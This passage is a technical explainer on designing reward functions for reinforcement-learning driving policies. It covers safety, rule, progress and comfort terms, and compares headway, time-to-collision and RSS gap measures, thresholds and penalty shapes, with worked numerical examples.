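# Safety margins and traffic-rule compliance as reward terms in automated driving

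## What a driving reward is and what behaviour it should produce

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers in automated driving use it to train programs that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle, mostly in simulators, where crashes injure no one. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use one such simulator, the open-source CARLA.

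The scoring formula is the reward function. Its designers have to express good driving in numbers, including the space a careful driver keeps around other people and the requirements of traffic law. Each part of the formula, such as a penalty for speeding or for following too closely, is a reward term. These terms matter a great deal because in reinforcement learning nobody shows the program the right action, so it learns only from the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with imitation learning, in which a program copies labelled examples of expert driving. If no term concerns the room a car leaves beside a cyclist, the program will learn to leave room only where some other term happens to favour it.

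### One short drive

Suppose a program is driving a car, called the ego vehicle, along a narrow city street with a cyclist ahead and a stop line further on. Several times a second, the program receives an observation, which might contain the ego vehicle's speed, the cyclist's position and speed, the lane markings and the distance to the stop line. From this it computes an action. In some designs the action is a steering angle and an acceleration, and in others it is a decision such as "change lane", which a conventional controller then carries out. The simulator moves the traffic forward by one time step, the reward function gives a number for that step, and the cycle repeats. The policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, which the designers wrote.

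The rewards of a whole drive add up to the return. Many algorithms discount, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks the further ahead the reward lies:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

G is the return, r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, so a policy trained with that discount factor would gain very little by slowing early for a distant stop line.

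Traffic differs from one drive to the next, so the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return over many drives, and it uses no other criterion. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimisation algorithm can be no better than the measure it optimises.

Many automated vehicles do not use reinforcement learning. A conventional motion planner can generate candidate paths, compute a cost for each and choose the one with the lowest cost. Knox and colleagues compare the terms used in several fields and treat a planner's cost as the reward multiplied by −1. The same design problems therefore apply to planners. A cost function that undervalues the cyclist's space leads a planner to the same path that a policy would learn from the matching reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of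 Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, extend their criticisms of driving rewards to planners in the same way.

### Four groups of terms

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in published driving rewards into four groups. Safety terms penalise collisions and, in some designs, closeness to other road users. Traffic-rule terms penalise such things as speeding or leaving the lane. Progress terms reward distance covered, speed or arrival at the destination. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and braking, abrupt steering, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Most of the papers in the review simply add the terms together, although some designers weight them or rank them in order of priority:

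r = r_safety + r_rules + r_progress + r_comfort

A small example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Each time step lasts two seconds (far longer than in a real system), and the designers award 0.1 points per metre of progress. The ego vehicle follows the cyclist, squeezes past, then brakes for the stop line.

| Step | What happens | Safety | Rules | Progress | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
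| 1 | Follows the cyclist at a good distance, covering 10 m | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | Crosses a solid centre line and passes too close, covering 16 m | −1.0 | −0.2 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | Brakes hard for the stop line, covering 12 m | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

Without discounting, the return is 2.2. If the ego vehicle had stayed behind the cyclist and slowed gently, it might have covered 10, 10 and 8 metres with no penalties, for a return of 2.8. Training under this reward therefore favours staying behind.

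If the designers replace the safety term with a penalty for collisions only, the −1.0 in the second step becomes 0, because the car did not touch the cyclist. The return of the first drive rises to 3.2, and squeezing past now scores higher than waiting. The sum stops after three steps, so the slower car gets no reward for the ten metres it has yet to cover. On a longer drive it would earn that reward later, and going faster would then raise the return only to the extent that the designers discount later rewards or, as some do, penalise every step.

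### Why a collision penalty is not enough

The example has the weakness that Abouelazm and colleagues describe. A collision-only penalty gives a drive with near misses the same score as a calm one. In its simplest form, the penalty also doesn't vary with severity, so it is the same for a bump at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

Collisions are also rare once a policy drives reasonably well. A policy that passes cyclists at thirty centimetres may finish many drives before it hits anyone, and each of those drives counts in its favour. When it does crash, the algorithm has to work out which of hundreds of earlier actions led to the collision. This is the credit-assignment problem, and Knox and colleagues count delayed feedback among the main difficulties of designing a reward for driving.

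Regulators who monitor automated vehicles face much the same shortage of information. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission separates lagging indicators of safety, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. The underlying research used SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A score that counted only crashes would miss almost four fifths of those events. The ratio depends on how the analysts defined a near-crash, but a designer who ignores near misses discards most of the available warnings.

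The obvious remedy is to penalise small distances as well as collisions. But keeping a distance is a means of avoiding harm, so rewarding it can distort behaviour in situations where more distance does not reduce harm. Knox and colleagues class rewards for increasing the distance to other vehicles as reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning without itself measuring a desired outcome. They think designers should define such shaping separately from the true reward.

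### Two layers of acceptable behaviour

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still drive in a way that people around it resent or misread. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, classify 21 driving behaviours on highways, in cities and at freight hubs. They define socially acceptable driving as complying with both the law and behavioural norms. Legal compliance covers speed limits, signals, right of way and other written obligations, which engineers can largely test against known facts. The behavioural norms are courtesy, predictability and a defensive posture towards other road users. People expect these of each other whether or not the law requires them, but these norms are harder to write down as a formula.

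Shinde and colleagues add that a vehicle that obeys the law but breaks the norms creates hazards in its interactions and erodes public trust. The claim is plausible, but they cite only a 2018 paper on estimating cognitive load for it and describe the whole taxonomy as illustrative, so it is best read as the judgement of experienced engineers.

The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) distinguished regulatory compliance from "social legitimacy", by which they meant conduct that other road users perceive as fair, courteous and appropriate. Several thought that compliance should go beyond a strict reading of the law. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) similarly argues that a physically safe but socially awkward vehicle can slow traffic, confuse people or provoke them into risky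 responses. These are views rather than measurements, but they show that people who build and study these systems regard norms as part of the task, and that a reward based only on traffic law would leave out something they care about.

Norms also depend on whose expectations count. Knox and colleagues include passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, manufacturers, regulators and society at large, and note that the weight each deserves may vary with the driving region and its culture. A passenger feels hard braking, a cyclist notices how close the car comes, and a driver behind may care mainly about not having to stop unnecessarily. Their interests also conflict, as when an overtaking manoeuvre benefits a passenger in a hurry but frightens a cyclist.

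Police and regulators must be able to recognise an automated vehicle, deal with it and hold it to the law. In October 2026, Japan proposed technical requirements for an external lamp that shows when a vehicle is driving itself, partly to help traffic enforcement. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, about 70% of respondents in surveys from Japan, the UK, the US and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside. The American road-safety agency NHTSA lists behavioural competencies, encounters with emergency responders and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions as possible topics for new guidance.

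### The behaviours that designers want to see

European law already describes much of the behaviour that a driving reward should produce. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force in amended form, sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle-standards forum had approved the first global regulations for such systems. One of these, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

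Taken together with the taxonomy, these rules yield a list of behaviours that an observer at the roadside could check:

- The vehicle does not tailgate. Shinde and colleagues treat following distance as a matter of safety and efficiency, since an overlong gap wastes road space.
- It leaves room for cyclists and pedestrians. The EU requirement to keep appropriate distances applies sideways as well as lengthways, and the vehicle must also anticipate vulnerable road users whom something hides from view.
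- It comes to a full stop at stop signs. In the taxonomy this behaviour falls under compliance alone, with no mention of safety, which suggests that the stop is due even at an empty junction.
- It yields to those who have right of way. At a left turn across oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal, Shinde and colleagues see both layers at work, the legal duty to give way and the courtesy of letting others go.
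- It does not block traffic needlessly. Waiting for a good reason is a different matter, and a British proposal from April 2026 would make that explicit in the guidance to the UN regulation. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it, slowing for traffic lights or waiting at an unprotected turn would not breach the rule against unreasonable disruption, even though other drivers have to adapt their speed.
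- It moves predictably. That means signalling its intentions and reacting early enough to keep its changes of speed gentle.

Most of these requirements come without numbers. The EU regulation refers to "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances" without specifying values. It does set numerical limits for vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, such a vehicle must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and its jerk within 5 m/s³. A designer can turn those two limits into a comfort term almost directly, but must look elsewhere for the gap to leave beside a cyclist, because the regulation gives no figure for it.

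Published reward functions cover only part of the list. The traffic-rule terms that Abouelazm and colleagues found mostly concern staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. They cite one paper that rewards respecting right of way, and none of their examples covers stop signs. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort.

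## Measuring the safety margin

A reward function can penalize a policy for losing its safety margin only if the designers can measure that margin at every time step. A simulator supplies the positions, speeds and dimensions of everything on the road, and the designers choose which measure of the margin to compute from them. The usual measures give different results in some ordinary situations, so this choice determines which kinds of bad driving the reward function fails to penalize.

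### Distance, headway and time-to-collision

The simplest measure is the distance from the front bumper of the ego vehicle to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. Simulators often report the centres of vehicles, so a designer who forgets to subtract half of each vehicle's length will overstate the gap by about one car length. Distance shows when two vehicles are about to touch, but it doesn't account for speed, so a ten-metre gap gets the same value in a car park, where it is generous, as on a motorway, where it is alarmingly short.

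Headway corrects for this by dividing the gap by the ego vehicle's speed:

headway = gap / v_ego

A gap of ten metres gives a headway of 2 seconds at 5 m/s (18 km/h) but only 0.4 seconds at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Traffic engineers sometimes measure from front bumper to front bumper instead, which adds the leader's length, so published headways are not always comparable. Headway also leaves out the leader's speed, so a headway of 2 seconds can describe both normal driving behind a car moving at the same speed and an emergency behind a stationary one.

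Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocity. For two vehicles in one lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_ego − v_lead) if the ego vehicle is faster, and infinite otherwise

Three invented situations show how far headway and TTC can diverge. The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s in each.

| Situation | Gap | Headway | TTC |
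|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating a car that is also doing 25 m/s | 20 m | 0.8 s | infinite |
| Approaching a stationary queue | 60 m | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Behind a car that has just pulled in at 30 m/s | 15 m | 0.6 s | infinite |

A reward term that uses only TTC does not penalise the tailgating, however long it lasts. Suppose the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard one second later. When the ego vehicle starts braking, the gap has shrunk to 16 metres and the TTC has dropped from infinity to 2 seconds. Two seconds later the cars collide, with the ego vehicle travelling 8 m/s faster than the leader. The TTC falls to a worrying value only when matching the leader's braking can no longer prevent the crash.

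*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) extends the example to automatic emergency braking, which in 2018 typically intervened at a TTC of one to two seconds. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, the closing speed is one centimetre per second. A system with a two-second threshold would not intervene until the gap had shrunk to two centimetres, so driving three centimetres behind another car would count as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues were proposing a rival system, but their arithmetic is right.

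Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless prefer TTC to distance and headway. They argue that a small TTC is distinctive of situations that demand an immediate response, while a small headway or distance need not mean danger. The other two rows of the table support this argument. With a seemingly comfortable headway of 2.4 seconds, a car that takes one second to react to the queue must then brake at almost 9 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The car that has just pulled in is drawing away at 5 m/s, so a headway penalty would punish the ego vehicle for a short gap that another driver created and that is already widening.

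TTC equals headway multiplied by v_ego / (v_ego − v_lead), so behind a vehicle that is moving forwards, TTC is always longer than headway. Any gap that fails a two-second TTC test therefore also fails a two-second headway test, but many gaps fail only the headway test. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared several indicators of traffic risk and found that headway was below its critical value in almost all the conflicts that TTC identified, while a considerable number of events were risky by headway but safe by TTC.

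Whether those extra events are false alarms depends on what the designers want from the term. TTC is the better guide if the policy has to recognise an emergency that has already begun, but it cannot teach a policy not to tailgate at a steady speed, because it only registers a gap that is closing. Tailgating matters to other people even when nobody crashes. *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, published by National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, describes tailgating as the behaviour that drivers find most irritating or intimidating in others. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a continuous risk term "such as TTC or headway" alongside a collision penalty, but choosing TTC alone would leave steady-speed tailgating unpenalised.

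### The RSS minimum gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) bases the safety margin on what would happen if the car in front braked hard, rather than on what will happen at present speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They began with the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For a driver following another car, they interpreted this as keeping enough distance to stop without hitting it.

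The calculation needs four assumptions: the ego vehicle's reaction time ρ, the acceleration a it might apply before reacting, the braking b_ego it can be relied on to achieve, and the hardest braking b_lead to expect from the lead car. As an example, suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the reaction time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead car.

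1. The leader starts to brake. For one more second the ego vehicle may still be accelerating, so it covers 25 + 1 = 26 metres and reaches 27 m/s.
2. The ego vehicle now brakes to a standstill, which takes 27² / (2 × 4) = 91.1 metres.
3. The leader has meanwhile stopped after 25² / (2 × 8) = 39.1 metres.
4. The ego vehicle has travelled 117.1 metres and the leader 39.1, so the gap at the start must have been at least 78 metres. At 25 m/s, that is a headway of 3.1 seconds.

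In symbols, the minimum gap is

d_min = v_ego ρ + ½aρ² + (v_ego + aρ)² / (2b_ego) − v_lead² / (2b_lead)

or zero if the result is negative. When the gap falls below this value, the ego vehicle has its reaction time in which to respond, and must then brake at b_ego or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so never hits the one in front, provided that the leader does not brake harder than b_lead or drive backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* supplies a computer-checked proof: *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to establish that the model is safe and optimal in the direction of travel.

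The derivation compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough when the leader has the stronger brakes, because once the speeds are equal the leader is always the slower car, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that this comparison can fail when the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes. For example, suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s², both at 25 m/s, and the car does not accelerate during its one-second reaction time. The formula gives a negative number, and so a required gap of zero. But the car gains two metres on the lorry before it reacts and another two before their speeds match, so if the gap were less than four metres, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. A designer who assigns each vehicle its own braking figures needs the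 paper's extended formula.

Under the worked example's assumptions, RSS classes all three gaps in the earlier table as too short. The tailgater needs 78 metres but has 20, and the car approaching the queue needs 117 but has 60. The gap behind the car that pulled in at 30 m/s is 15 metres and growing, but RSS still requires 61 metres because that car could brake hard. RSS therefore catches what headway and TTC each miss, but it also flags the third gap, which many drivers would simply allow to widen.

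Its answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and keeps both cars at 25 m/s.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| No acceleration during the reaction time | 64 m | 2.6 s |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 48 m | 1.9 s |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 86 m | 3.4 s |
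| Leader stops instantly | 117 m | 4.7 s |

More than half of the original 78 metres comes from the assumption that the leader can brake twice as hard as the ego vehicle. If both brake at 8 m/s², 32.5 metres are enough. Sensors measure the speeds, but someone has to choose how much braking to assume for each car.

Researchers were slow to use RSS in reward functions. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no reinforcement-learning driver that used it. Members of the same group then included it in a reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). Their reward combines a fixed clearance around each vehicle with one that adapts the RSS calculation to the speeds involved.

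### Room at the side

None of the lengthways measures covers a close pass. A car that overtakes a cyclist at a distance of thirty centimetres may have an infinite TTC throughout, because the two are moving in parallel and would never touch if both held their course. The relevant measure is lateral clearance, the distance from the side of the vehicle (mirrors included) to the nearest part of the other person, bicycle or car.

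Several countries publish minimum passing distances. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. For a pedestrian walking in the road, it advises at least 2 metres and a low speed. German law requires at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. These figures are easy to use as thresholds, but a fixed distance does not account for how steadily a particular cyclist is riding.

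RSS computes lateral clearance in the same spirit as the following gap. Each party might drift towards the other during its reaction time and then correct. If both are initially going straight, each drifts by

s = ½aρ² + (aρ)² / (2b)

where a and b are now sideways acceleration and sideways braking. The minimum clearance is the sum of the two drifts plus a small margin for ordinary wobble.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests starting values: a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², a margin of 10 centimetres, and reaction times of 1 second for the ego vehicle and 2 seconds for other road users. With these values, the ego vehicle might drift 12.5 centimetres and the other road user 50, so the minimum clearance is about 73 centimetres, less than half of the British figure. Intel chose the values so that two-metre-wide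 cars could pass each other in three-metre lanes, and the calculation does not account for how cyclists move. If the designer assumes a cyclist can accelerate sideways at 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.2, the minimum rises to 1.85 metres.

The lateral formula doesn't include forward speed, so it gives the same clearance whether a car passes a cyclist at 20 or 80 km/h. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave more room at higher speeds. A designer who wants that behaviour has to add it, perhaps by making the margin grow with the ego vehicle's speed.

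RSS does handle traffic in neighbouring lanes better than plain distance does. Some reward functions use the distance to the nearest vehicle in any direction, so a car travelling normally in the next lane can count as a greater threat than a stopped car straight ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways gaps are both too small. Two cars side by side in their own lanes count as safe because the sideways gap is large enough, as does a car some way behind a cyclist because the lengthways gap is large enough.

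Parked cars need separate treatment because, although they do not drift, their doors can open. The RSS definitions take the worst case over every point of a vehicle, so they apply to vehicles of any shape, including a car with an open door. While the door is still closed, however, the simulator may report a car with flat sides, and a designer who wants the policy to stay out of the door's reach will have to add the door's width to the margin.

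### Choosing the threshold

Designers must decide how much margin is enough before a measure can serve as a standard of behaviour. For human drivers, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends a gap of at least two seconds on roads with faster traffic, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. National Highways tells drivers to check the gap by picking a fixed object, such as a bridge or road sign, and timing how long after the vehicle ahead they reach it.

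German drivers learn to keep a following distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. This is a headway of 1.8 seconds at any speed. At 25 m/s, the German rule gives 45 metres and the British rule gives 50, both well below the 78 metres in the RSS example. The tailgater's 20-metre gap is shorter than all three distances.

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) describes the RSS following gap as a mathematical formulation of the two-second rule. The gap is close to two seconds only under certain assumptions, and some engineers pick their assumptions to produce that result. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s². The ego vehicle's braking value is chosen so that the gap roughly matches the German rule. At 100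 km/h, these values give a gap of about 48 metres.

The fitted version still improves on the rule of thumb because it accounts for the leader's speed. If the leader is doing only 72 km/h, the RSS gap rises to about 72 metres, while the half-speedometer rule still gives 50. But the gap no longer follows from independent evidence about brakes and reactions, because the engineers chose the braking figure to reproduce a gap people already accepted.

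IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists what designers of safety models must assume about other road users in a set of common scenarios. When the automated vehicle is behind another vehicle, designers must set a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. When it is beside a cyclist or pedestrian, they must set limits on that person's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and reaction time. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview gives the limits as symbols without values, so two companies can follow the same standard and keep quite different gaps.

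The range of defensible values for pedestrian speed is wide. IEEE's accompanying literature review found average walking speeds of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at junctions, but a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across, which is about as fast as the best sprinters ever recorded. A car that allowed for the maximum would have to assume that any pedestrian near the kerb could run into the road at that speed.

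When IEEE prepared the overview, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules for automated vehicles let designers assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping classifies any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using 10 m/s² for the leader and 5 m/s² for the ego vehicle changes both braking figures in the worked example and gives a distance of 68 metres, or 2.7 seconds.

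IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard, so a vehicle that misjudges distances needs an extra allowance. In May 2026 the group published an amendment that covers more scenarios and road users. According to IEEE (2026), eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, have a vote in the group, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. The industry therefore has a large say in what counts as foreseeable.

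### Worst-case gaps and dense traffic

Critics of RSS accept the derivation but doubt that anyone could drive with the gaps it produces. Koopman and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle can't know how good the leader's brakes and tyres are, and that worn tread, overheated brakes, a slope or a bend may weaken its own braking. If a slippery road halves both braking figures in the worked example, the minimum gap grows from 78 to 130 metres. A single gap for all conditions would have to be long enough for an icy hill, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a vehicle that kept it. They propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, each with its own limits. The gap on a dry, flat road can then be much shorter, but the vehicle has to identify its current region correctly.

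Intel's documentation makes a similar point about cities. At 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, assuming that a car may accelerate at about 4 m/s² before reacting raises the required gap from 40 to about 80 metres. German drivers would normally leave 25. Intel warns that a car cannot take part in dense traffic if the assumed minimum and maximum braking differ too much. It also considers but rejects shortening the gap when the ego vehicle does not plan to accelerate, partly because a car can gain speed unintentionally downhill.

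Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2017, writing that choosing the parameters involves a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If a car has to allow for the one ahead braking infinitely hard, it must treat every moving car as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry roads and ice. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the same position with the example of a race car. A vehicle that always allowed for the car ahead having racing brakes would be safe from rear-end crashes, but it would worsen traffic flow and probably annoy other drivers. Mobileye adds that one country could require larger gaps while another put more weight on fitting into traffic.

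Other researchers have tried to shorten the gap without simply assuming more favorable values. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* extends RSS to include steering around an obstacle, as well as braking, as a way to avoid a collision. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded paths of nearby vehicles. Its developers expect this to reduce excessive caution. But emergency braking is rare, and a minute of cruising provides very little evidence of how hard a vehicle can stop.

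Tuning the parameters addresses the complaint about traffic but gives up part of the guarantee, because the proof holds only while the leader brakes no harder than assumed. With the values fitted to the German rule of thumb, a car at 25 m/s may follow 42 metres behind another at the same speed. The same calculation requires 50 metres if the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the maximum that designers should expect under German rules.

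## Turning the margin into a penalty

After choosing a measure of the margin and a threshold, designers must decide how many points the ego vehicle loses as the margin shrinks. Some omit this penalty. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for example, deducts 40 points for a crash and 40 for leaving the road, but nothing for driving close to another vehicle. Designers who do penalise closeness can choose from several shapes of penalty function, and the shape affects how much reward the policy gains by recovering part of a lost margin.

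### Four shapes for one threshold

The table compares four penalties on TTC with an invented threshold of 4 seconds. Designers can apply the same shapes to headway or distance.

| TTC | Fixed charge | Proportional to the shortfall | Inverse (1/TTC) | Logarithmic, at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.9 s | 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 2 s | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 s | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
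| 0.4 s | 1 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The fixed penalty gives the policy a strong incentive to stay above 4 seconds, but it is the same at 3.9 seconds as at 0.4. When the margin is far below 4 seconds, increasing it slightly therefore doesn't reduce the penalty.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward by a fixed penalty factor instead of subtracting a penalty from it. The policy earns reward only for progress along its route. At each step, the program projects the motion of all road users one second ahead. If the ego vehicle would overlap another road user, it earns half the usual reward for the next 500 simulator steps (50 seconds in their CARLA training), even after the danger has passed.

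With a proportional penalty, every tenth of a second of TTC that the car recovers reduces the penalty by the same amount, so the training algorithm can improve the policy gradually. Just below the threshold, however, the penalty is so small that a small gain in progress can outweigh it. Designers who want the car to keep a 4-second margin may need to set the threshold higher or give the term more weight. The logarithmic penalty also starts from zero, but it grows by the same amount each time the TTC halves. A drop from 4 seconds to 3 adds 0.12 points and a drop from 2 to 1 adds 0.30, so the incentive to recover grows as contact approaches.

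In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe the inverse of TTC as a more realistic penalty than a constant one. This penalty jumps at the threshold and then rises without limit. If a car closes on an obstacle at constant speed in a simulator that runs ten steps a second, the penalties total about 29 points as the TTC falls from 1 second to 0.1. A collision penalty of 20 would be smaller than that total, and a few such approaches could outweigh every other term in the reward.

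*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) penalises short gaps both in front of and behind the ego vehicle. The penalty is an inverse function of distance, with constants in the denominators that can keep it finite. If both gaps count equally, the total penalty is smallest when the ego vehicle is midway between its neighbours, so a tailgater can cause it to move closer to the car ahead.

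A margin penalty of any shape is usually paired with a collision penalty. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) combines a time-to-collision penalty with a 50-point deduction for a crash, because the policy can still crash, particularly early in training.

### A risk field around each road user

All four shapes use a single number, whereas a car needs room both lengthways and sideways. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues combine the two directions in a "risk field", a penalty that is highest at contact and fades with distance:

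P = [ ((|d_x| − c_x) / r_x)^p_x + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^p_y + 1 ]^(−4)

Here d_x and d_y are the lengthways and sideways distances between the centres of the two vehicles, and c_x and c_y are the distances at which their bodies would touch, so |d_x| − c_x is the bumper-to-bumper gap. The desired clearances are r_x and r_y, and the exponents p_x and p_y are 2 or 4, depending on the encounter.

The formula needs a correction that sets negative gaps to zero, and the figures below include it. For two cars in the same lane, |d_y| − c_y is negative, and an even exponent makes it positive. If both cars are two metres wide and exactly in line, the printed formula gives a penalty close to zero even when they are bumper to bumper.

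The penalty is then 1 at contact. When the car has exactly the desired clearance in one direction and none in the other, the penalty is 1/16, or about 0.06. A car with half its desired clearance loses 0.78 points with an exponent of 4 and 0.41 with an exponent of 2. The larger exponent keeps the penalty high over more of the distance and concentrates the fall just inside the desired clearance, so the policy gains most by backing off there. Very close to contact the curve is almost flat, so most of the incentive to back off has to come from the collision penalty.

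Each neighbour has two such fields, and each field contributes half of the risk penalty. One uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthways and 0.5 metres sideways, whatever the speed. The other uses clearances that depend on speed. For a car following another, the lengthways clearance is the RSS minimum gap, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 6 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the leader. If both cars are travelling at 6 m/s, the top speed in the experiment, the calculation is:

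1. During its reaction time, the ego vehicle covers 1.8 + 0.27 = 2.07 metres and reaches 7.8 m/s.
2. It then brakes to a standstill in 7.8² / (2 × 4) = 7.61 metres.
3. The leader stops in 6² / (2 × 8) = 2.25 metres.
4. The desired gap is 2.07 + 7.61 − 2.25 = 7.4 metres, a headway of 1.2 seconds.

At that gap the two fields together subtract only 0.03 points per step from the ego vehicle's reward. The penalty rises to 0.24 at 5 metres, 0.45 at 3 metres and 0.89 at 1 metre. Driving at top speed adds 1 point per step, so a car 5 metres behind the leader still receives a net positive reward. But it would do better to drop back to 7.4 metres. It would lose 2.4 metres of progress once, and the lower penalty makes up for that in about two seconds, ignoring discounting and the other terms.

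The settings change with the type of encounter:

| Encounter | Basis of the speed-dependent penalty | Exponent lengthways | Exponent sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | The leader brakes hard while the ego vehicle is still accelerating | 4 | 2 |
| Oncoming | Both vehicles accelerate towards each other, then brake | 2 | 4 |
| Static obstacle | The ego vehicle must be able to stop in time | 2 | 4 |
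| Crossing paths | TTC, on a logarithmic scale | 4 | 4 |

For crossing paths, the exponents apply only to the fixed field. The program draws a circle around each vehicle and calculates when the circles would meet if both vehicles accelerated towards each other. The penalty starts at a TTC of 7 seconds, reaches 0.30 at 3.5 seconds and stops growing at 0.7 seconds. Delavari and colleagues list rewards from other designers that instead measure this danger by the time between the ego vehicle leaving a conflict area and another vehicle arriving there.

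The sideways settings are much weaker than the lengthways ones. If neither vehicle is drifting, the published parameters give a speed-dependent sideways clearance of less than 3 centimetres, so nearly all of the margin comes from the fixed half metre. A car that passes at half a metre loses about 0.03 points per step. The Highway Code advises three times that distance when overtaking a cyclist. The experiment involved vehicles and static obstacles, so anyone who reuses the reward on roads with cyclists should increase r_y.

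When several road users are nearby, the penalty depends only on the riskiest one. This prevents a busy street from producing an enormous penalty merely because it contains many cars. It also means that squeezing between two parked vans incurs no larger penalty than passing equally close to one of them, although the car between the vans has no room to swerve if something goes wrong.

### Fewer collisions, more departures from the road

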